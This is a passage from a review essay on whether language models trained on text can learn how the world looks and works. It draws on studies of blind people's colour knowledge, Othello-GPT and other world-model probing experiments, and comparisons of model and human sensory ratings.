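The researchers considered two other explanations for the poor results on colour. The first was Locke's argument that blind people can learn a statue's shape from a description because they know shapes by touch, but have no experience of colour to connect with colour words. The researchers could not rule this out. The second was that people rarely mention animals' colours. The researchers knew of no evidence for this, but the book counts by Paik and colleagues later provided some, at least for objects with one typical colour. Blind people may therefore hear the colour of an elephant much less often than its *D* score suggests.

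### Word statistics or inference

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan thought Kim and colleagues had dismissed a simpler explanation, that blind people could learn what animals look like from which words occur together. They used programs that learn by predicting which words appear near each other. Such a program gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. It cannot reason from one fact to another. Lewis and colleagues measured how close animal names such as "shark" were to words such as "skin" and "feathers", and to each other. The results correlated with how people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The vectors also grouped the animals roughly as biologists do, so word statistics also contain the knowledge of kinds that blind people might reason from.

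Bedny's group agreed that language is probably the main source of this knowledge, but disagreed that people learn it by tracking words. Their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), pointed out that on every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program. The program also made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. The group argued that if someone tells you "florbs" are a type of bird, you know they have wings and feathers without reading a thousand sentences about them.

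A second letter made the opposite criticism of the original study. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, counted words in film and television subtitles and found that "elephant" appears more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "grey". If what blind people hear is misleading, they might get colours wrong and still be learning by remembering what they hear. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, replied that blind people are still more likely to name an animal's usual colour than an unusual one. A listener who hears about a white elephant or the Pink Panther understands that these are exceptions, which a count of neighbouring words does not show.

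Simple counts, however, are the weakest version of the statistical view. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) used word vectors to predict which adjectives blind and sighted English speakers associate with each colour. Vectors trained on fiction made the best predictions, outperforming GPT-4. Experiments that altered the training text showed that the vectors learned these associations mostly from indirect patterns, in which two words are linked because they appear with the same other words. For instance, "red" and "hot" could become linked because both appear with "fire", even if nobody wrote them next to each other.

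The two views predict different things for a language model. If word statistics are enough, a model's knowledge of an object's appearance should depend on how much informative text mentions the object or words related to it, and more text should improve its knowledge of colour along with everything else. If knowledge of appearance comes mainly from inference, a model should do best on features that follow from an object's kind, make sensible mistakes, such as thinking hippos are furry, and handle invented animals like florbs well. Bedny's group thought models would learn appearance better from text if they made such inferences, "implicitly or explicitly", and did not claim that models are incapable of this.

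Both views therefore allow a text-only model to learn a great deal about how things look. Both can also be true of a modern language model, which is far better at combining information than the programs Lewis and colleagues used. A large model could store the fact that flamingos are pink and also infer that florbs have feathers.

### Why things have the colours they have

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) supported the inference view. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), 20 blind and 19 sighted adults in the experiments named common colours for 54 objects, and only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones.

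The groups gave much more similar answers when the researchers asked how likely two objects of the same type were to share a colour. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, but that two books might well not. The researchers also asked whether two people would use an object in the same way. Participants expected cars to vary in colour but not in use, and natural objects such as leaves to vary in use but not in colour. So the blind participants were not simply rating natural things as more uniform in every respect.

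The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that its people used for power. Participants had never encountered these objects in life or in language, yet both groups judged them much as they judged real ones. For real objects, blind people had distinguished a little less sharply than sighted people between natural things and ordinary manufactured ones, but this difference disappeared for the imaginary objects. Word statistics could have helped participants because "gem" is a familiar word, but they still had to apply what they knew about gems to a new case, which is close to what Bedny's group mean by inference.

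A blind person can also be wrong about an object's colour and still have a good understanding of how colour works. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat and stay warm. Someone with Locke's misunderstanding, who took a colour word for a texture, could not have given that reason.

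### Comparing blind people with GPT-4

The closest comparison so far between blind people and a language model is *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, a 2025 conference paper by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues. They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helped only one object do its job.

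Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from having them, with no detectable difference in the size of the effect. Across all objects, individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people's answers. GPT-4's answers had a lower correlation, about 0.5, with those of both blind and sighted participants. It also gave some strange answers, including a very high number of colours for scrapbooking tape.

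Hauptman and colleagues also compared the differences within pairs. On this measure, GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people and 0.23 with sighted people, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 resembles blind people more than sighted people, because with only 30 pairs, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.55.

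When the researchers asked for reasons, a blind participant said that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but its answer about the manual began "Most I've seen", as a sighted person would say. Its explanations may copy what people say without showing how it arrived at the number. Hauptman and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 has something like a causal understanding of colour or relies on its much larger memory.

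Memory clearly accounts for some differences. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer, but many do not know the colour of a polar bear. GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. A gap in a blind person's knowledge is therefore weak evidence that text lacks the fact, which may be in many books that the person never read or has forgotten. All of GPT-4's results here call for caution, because the researchers describe the version they used as trained only on text, but OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that can accept images and has not published its training data.

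Another recent study compared language models with colour-blind people, most of whom see some colours. *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* (Neuroscience News) reports that colour-blind and other adults associated very similar colours with abstract concepts and invented words, while GPT's associations were consistent but quite different. One question was "What color is anger?" (Savchuk, 2025, *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*). These questions have no correct answers, so the mismatch shows that GPT lacks some human associations, but not that it is wrong about any object.

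### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind and sighted people may store knowledge differently even when they give the same answer. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people's brains as they thought about the colours of familiar objects. In both groups, objects of similar colour produced similar patterns of activity in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's left side. In sighted people, this also happened in regions involved in seeing colour, but in blind people it did not.

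Sighted people therefore seem to know colours in two ways, and blind people in only one. A model trained on text could at best have something like the knowledge that both groups share. Brain scans can't show how much sighted people's additional way of knowing colours lets them do beyond recognizing and imagining them. A blind person who knows that ripe bananas are yellow can draw the same conclusions from that fact as anyone else.

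### How far the comparison with text-only models goes

Blind people lack one sense, while a text-only model lacks all of them. Blind people can still hear, smell, handle objects and move around, and their brains evolved in ancestors who could see. These advantages are clearest in their knowledge of shape. Blind participants had probably never touched a giraffe, but they had touched legs, necks and many familiar animals, and they could use this experience to understand a description.

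*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, by Mamus, Speed and colleagues, gives evidence of how much handling objects contributes to what blind people know about them. The researchers asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth or early childhood, and 30 sighted ones, to express words through silent gestures. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for objects that people can pick up. In a separate task, they also listed fewer perceptual features for animals.

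Colour is a better test of what language can teach, because touch and hearing provide nothing like it. But blind people still understand explanations of colour partly through things they have experienced. The participant who thought polar bears were black, for example, knew what it is to be cold. Harnad's argument about the zebra allows for this kind of learning. Unlike a text-only model, blind people have already grounded a basic stock of words, so their success with colour does not refute him.

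Human-level intelligence clearly doesn't depend on the visual data that LeCun counts, and lacking language may impair some kinds of thinking more than blindness does. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) cites studies in which deaf children without access to a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's minds, although they could see. LeCun could still argue that a general intelligence needs some contact with the physical world, through any of the senses. Studies of blind people can't settle that, because all blind people have had such contact. A blind child with a hand on a cup can feel it move when someone pushes the table.

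## Experiments that train models on small artificial worlds

Researchers can isolate what symbols alone can teach, which studies of blind people cannot do, by building a small world whose true state they can calculate at every moment. They record what happens in it as a sequence of tokens and train a network to predict the next token, without giving it the state. Then they test whether the network has inferred the state. If it has, it has a world model in the weaker sense.

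### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records where each new disc went but omits the colour changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-type network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, since the game starts with discs on the other four. The training data did not include the facts that there is a board, that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that discs have colours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 tournament games.

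On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on tournament games. An untrained network made illegal predictions 93% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

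They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the improvement came from what the network had learned.

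Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. The noise of an engine tells a listener how fast it is running, but changing the noise would not change the speed. Li and colleagues therefore changed the represented board and observed the effect on the predictions. They gave the network part of a game and picked one square, for example a square with a white disc that they wanted to turn black. They then adjusted the activations *x* in small steps until the probe read the altered board:

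*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited information. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted every missing or illegal move as an error.

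Over 1,000 positions, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The list of moves in the input was the same as before, so a network that relied only on patterns in that list would not be expected to switch to these particular moves. A further 1,000 tests used altered boards that legal play can never produce. The network could not have memorised what follows such a board, yet it made only 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses a representation of the board.

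### A simpler way to read the board

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained their probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for "black" cannot easily account for the switch. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could then flip a disc just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated edit.

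In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer. Neither this network nor one with eight layers can replay a game one move at a time, since a game can last 60 moves. Both have to estimate the board from the whole list of moves at once. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so it probably combines several methods.

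Most of this work used small networks of one type. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the layout of the board.

### A robot on a grid

Bender and Koller thought that a learner could use tests to learn what a program means only if its developers had built in the ability to recognise them. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network without building in that ability. Their programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program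 of six to ten instructions that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never included the grids in between.

The researchers then gave the network 10,000 new sets of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote worked. As it wrote them, the researchers used probes to predict from its activations the robot's position and direction at that point in the program, and whether an obstacle would be in front of the robot. The combined score was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the most powerful of three probes. In the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of correct programs.

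Even if the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, a powerful probe might learn to carry out the instructions and calculate the robot's position itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, all five instructions got new meanings, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new results from the old activations. If the activations held only the starting grid and the instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

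The new probes did worse. The most powerful probe's score fell from 82.3% to 80.6% when left and right swapped meanings, and to 76.1% when every instruction changed meaning. The middle probe's score fell from 79.1% to 76.7% and 66.7%, respectively. Swapping left and right mostly turns the robot's path into its mirror image, which is easy to convert, so we would expect a small drop if the activations represented the true path. But a high score from a powerful probe means little on its own, since the most powerful probe reached 76.1% on meanings that the network had never encountered. Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations, so their study is weaker evidence than the Othello-GPT study that a network uses what it represents.

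Networks that learn from images also need to be compared with an untrained baseline. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small network on the views of an agent moving at random through a grid. A linear probe on the trained network identified which of four directions the agent was facing 64.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The same kind of probe reached 54.7% on an untrained network, so training added only ten percentage points. The study averaged just three training runs and had no text-trained network for comparison.

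### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a world closer to everyday life, the streets of Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

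On the usual tests, nearly 100% of the three networks' next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The first network also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept the intersections in their real positions and added a false street only when a route would otherwise make no sense. The map from the random-walk network had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional mistakes did not explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

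They also devised two measures of coherence. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. The compression score measures how often the network allowed the same continuations after both routes. The distinction score is for routes that lead to different situations, where some continuations are possible after only one of the two routes. It measures how many of those continuations the network also allowed after only that route. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

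Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance per turn | 50% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
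| Shortest paths, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The training texts for shortest paths averaged about 41 tokens, or roughly 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of routes that long (1 − 0.99³⁸) would include at least one detour. The first network failed on 31%, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

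The random-walk network also produced an impossible map, but it coped with detours at half of all turns. An incoherent map is therefore a sign that a network may fail on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't make failure certain.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could predict the planets' paths from Johannes Kepler's ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, totaling 20 billion tokens, with each planet's coordinates sorted into 7,000 bins. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

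Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples and trained it further to predict the rest. It did poorly. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and not on distance at all. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

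The comparison may have been somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's path hardly depends on its mass, so a network that receives only positions has little from which to infer the mass. This could explain errors in the overall size of the force, but not the poor predictions along a single orbit, where the mass never changes.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. To an untrained network, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two tokens. Even after 20 billion tokens, the original network had learned only roughly which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the inputs during training so that the networks would learn to correct their own mistakes.

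These networks predicted well, but which law they represented depended on how much of the past they received. For short time steps Δ*t*, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM*(Δ*t*)² **r**(*t*) / |**r**(*t*)|³

Here *M* is the sun's mass, and the last term comes from the pull of gravity. When a network received only two positions, linear probes read the force from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it received 100 positions, the probes read the ellipse better than the force. The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to errors. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't necessarily lead a network to represent the underlying force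 law.

The evidence that the two-position network uses Newton's law is weaker than it looks. The force is roughly proportional to **r**(*t* + Δ*t*) − 2**r**(*t*) + **r**(*t* − Δ*t*), so a linear probe can easily extract the force's direction and strength from any network that keeps the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one. Liu and colleagues did not test whether editing the represented force changed the predictions accordingly.

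### How a good predictor can have a poor world model

Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network has fully recovered one of these worlds if it allows exactly the legal next tokens in every possible context. But a network can get nearly all of them right without coming close to recovering the world. In one of their examples, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that ignores all previous moves and picks a column at random has no information about the state of the grid, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

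Much of the difference in the taxi results comes from how closely the test routes resembled each network's training data. After a forced detour, the route so far is usually no longer a shortest path, so nothing like it appears in the first network's training data, and the network's low loss doesn't guarantee good answers there. Random walks include every kind of legal turn, and the network trained on them handled detours well. When the researchers applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games did well on both measures and handled forced moves well, while the one trained on tournament games failed immediately. However, there were about 30 times as many random walks as shortest paths, and nearly 180 times as many random games as tournament games, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of having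 more of it.

Unfamiliar sequences cannot explain why the random-walk network had a compression score of only 0.50. Networks may also learn just enough of the state to predict the next token. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, and found that when a network output the wrong board, the legal moves on it often still matched those on the true board. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. But the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied represented states differently even when they led to the same next-token predictions.

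The studies also tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained for. The orbit study tested whether a network trained further on a new task would use the correct state. A network can pass the first test and fail the second.

### Differences from written text

Othello-GPT contradicts the view that predicting tokens can teach a network only surface patterns. It provides much less evidence about whether real text contains what people know about tables and cups. A list of moves completely determines the board, but no sentence about a kitchen comes close to determining where everything in it is. Zhu describes the general case with two probabilities, one for how the state of the world changes and one for what an observer receives from each state. Written text adds a further step, because a writer decides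 which observations to report.

Because of reporting bias, ordinary text may also be more like shortest paths than random walks, since writers seldom work through everything that could happen to an object. If so, a model could do well on familiar situations and still fail when one detail changes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models from 2024, which they tested on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could still be true, and its compression score was only 0.21.

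Every Othello game in the training data was legal, and every robot program did what its text showed. Human writing contains mistakes, lies and fiction, so a network trained on it has to distinguish reliable statements from unreliable ones. The inputs in the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues did include errors, and a moderate amount of error improved the predictions. But those errors were random and averaged out to zero, whereas a mistake that thousands of writers copy from each other does not.

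Natural text also has an advantage over these artificial sequences, because writers often state rules, describe situations directly and correct one another. Books about Othello, for example, explain that trapped discs change colour, and many include pictures of the board made from letters or symbols. A language model can learn from all of this, whereas Othello-GPT had to infer the board from the moves alone.

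## What models trained on real text represent about the physical world

Researchers can compare a language model with things that people have measured separately, such as how similar two colours look, where cities are, or how strongly people associate a word with touch. They can't write down the true state of the world behind the books and web pages it learned from, as they could for an Othello board. Models learn a good deal about these measured things from text, but how closely they match people depends heavily on what researchers ask and how they ask it.

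### Colours, directions and places

The models studied before 2025 are now obsolete, but many were text-only, which makes the results easier to interpret. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the representations of colour words in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which distances correspond to the differences people see. The researchers put each colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "I have a red skirt", and averaged the model's activations. They then ranked pairs of 18 common colours by similarity in the model and in CIELAB, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

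The best layers had correlations of 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions in CIELAB, the correlations were no longer significant, so the models had learned, at least roughly, how colours relate to each other. However, fastText, a much simpler program that learns from neighbouring words, also scored 0.23.

A linear probe seemed to do much better. It predicted where 330 colour samples lie in the CIELAB colour space, and with ELECTRA's best layer it explained 78 percentage points more of the variation than a probe trained on shuffled colours. But simple counts of neighbouring words reached 70 to 72 points, and all these scores are questionable because of how the probe's inputs were built. Each sample's input was an average of colour-word vectors, weighted by how many of 51 people had used each word for it. If 30 people called a sample blue and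 21 called it green, the input mixed the vectors for "blue" and "green" in those proportions. A probe could use the proportions even if the vectors were meaningless, as long as they were different enough. The high score therefore partly reflects how people name colours, and the comparison with shuffled colours does not correct for this.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use a few examples to connect a whole set of words to a small world. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 typed grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast". In the hardest test, the examples covered only some of the words, such as "north" and "east", and the model had to produce others, such as "south". In a colour version, the examples gave the red, green and blue values of basic colours and shades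 of red, and the model had to name shades of blue.

GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated each world. "North" might now mean east and "east" south, and "red" might be paired with the code for another colour. This made memorised answers wrong but kept the relations between the words. As a further control, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations.

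| Words missing from the examples | Original world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3's first answer. The scores are low, even though a partial answer such as "red" for "deep tuscan red" counted as correct. More importantly, rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 must have been using the relations between the words. None of the GPT-2 models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, scored above 14%.

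In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, represents where real places are. They recorded the activations on the last token of each place's name and trained linear probes to predict its latitude and longitude from them. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 90% of the variation. A probe that identified only a place's country would also score high, because most of the variation is between countries. When the researchers left a country out of the probe's training, predictions for that country got worse but were still better than chance. The probe tended to get the country's relative position right but not its actual location.

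A model can learn spatial relations without performing spatial computations. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that some properties of maps can emerge from counts of how often words occur together. Writers mention neighbouring cities together, and a probe could detect the resulting pattern whether or not the model uses it to plan a journey.

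Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to judge the similarity of pairs of stimuli that differed in pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonant, taste or musical timbre. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six cases, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. The researchers expected GPT-4 to improve most on colour because it had also been trained on images, but it did not.

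### How people and models rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using two collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, emotional arousal, size and concreteness. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and compared the models' ratings with the human ones for about 4,400 words.

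GPT-4's correlation with the average human rating was 0.93 for pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The next table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that a model's ratings matched people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched each other.

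| Model | Non-sensorimotor features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title therefore describes the other three models better than GPT-4. For sight, touch and actions with the hand or arm, GPT-4's ratings even matched individual people's ratings slightly better than those people's ratings matched each other. But a model can reach this level of agreement and still make many errors. Suppose each person's rating is a shared value plus random personal variation, and two people's ratings correlate at ρ. A model that gave exactly the shared values would correlate with each person at √ρ. If ρ is 0.49, that perfect model would reach 0.70, while a model that only matched the human level would reach 0.49.

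Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models and people treated the same words as similar across all the senses together, or across all the actions together. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when looks and taste are included. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor features (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), but much lower for actions (1.87). For the two Google models, agreement was more than two standard deviations lower for both senses and actions, with no significant difference between the two.

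The researchers suggest two explanations for the weakness. Writers may describe movements less often than sights or sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More text could correct the weakness in the first case but perhaps not in the second, and ratings can't distinguish between the two.

A rating also measures something narrower than knowledge of a sensation. The models initially responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word. A model could answer perfectly using only information about what people report. A model with detailed information about lemons could still answer poorly if it misinterpreted the scale. Many words also have several meanings, and a bat in a cave involves different senses from a bat in a player's hands. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* avoids this problem by providing ratings of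 ambiguous words in context.

### What a little training on ratings can add

If poor ratings partly reflect misuse of the scale, a modest amount of training should improve them, even for words not used in the training. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between how the model and people arranged the test words, based on all the sensory and motor ratings combined, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

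The original model, GPT-4o-mini, can process images, but it did worst on sight, where its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the score on the English test, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about actions rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

These gains suggest that the model already contained much of the relevant information and needed to learn how to express it as a rating, since a few thousand ratings could hardly have taught it how people experience hundreds of other words in another language. But the improvement did not carry over well between formats. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on questions and answers about the senses instead of numerical ratings, its ratings were little better than the original model's. They describe the successful training as reorganizing the model's representations, because the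 words it rated most accurately before training mostly differed from those it rated most accurately afterwards.

The experiment shows that a poor rating from an untrained model is weak evidence that the information is missing. It does not show that the information came from text, because GPT-4o-mini is multimodal.

### Whether images help

Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images helps, reasoning that it should help most with features closely related to vision. People's visual ratings of words correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of how easily a word brings an image to mind and at 0.62 with concreteness, but at only about 0.01 with taste. The researchers then compared GPT-4, which they class as trained on images, with the text-only GPT-3.5. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in matching people's ratings. This relation explained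 70% of the variation in improvement across 18 features, and 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its visual training, however. GPT-3.5 had already come close to people on pleasantness, so a better model had more room to improve elsewhere. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot and say they could not isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion that language models do poorly on sensory and motor features, but it also suggests that GPT-4 may not have needed images to get so close to people.

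Ciaccio and Rinaldi (*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, 2025) describe the visual models' advantage as evidence that experience adds to what language provides. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains, and when a model with added sensory input would outperform one without it. Comparing models that share the same text-only starting point is a better way to answer these questions.

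Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, which tested 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, touch, taste or smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether frying or steaming fish is louder. The models received only text, so those trained on images had to rely on what they had learned in training.

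| Text-only model | Score | Version with visual training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that visual training gives no clear advantage. Scores improved in every pair, but only by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the additional training included text as well as images. Using a larger text-only model helped much more. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much models gain from the larger amounts of visual data developers have used since.

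Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best overall model, scored 91.6% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88.0% for people. On visual questions it scored 60.0%, compared with 85.2% for people. A simple lack of sensory knowledge does not fit this pattern. Many visual questions required the model to transform a shape, for example by rotating the number 7, whereas most questions about the other senses compared familiar things. The model may therefore have had more trouble with spatial reasoning than with facts about what things look like.

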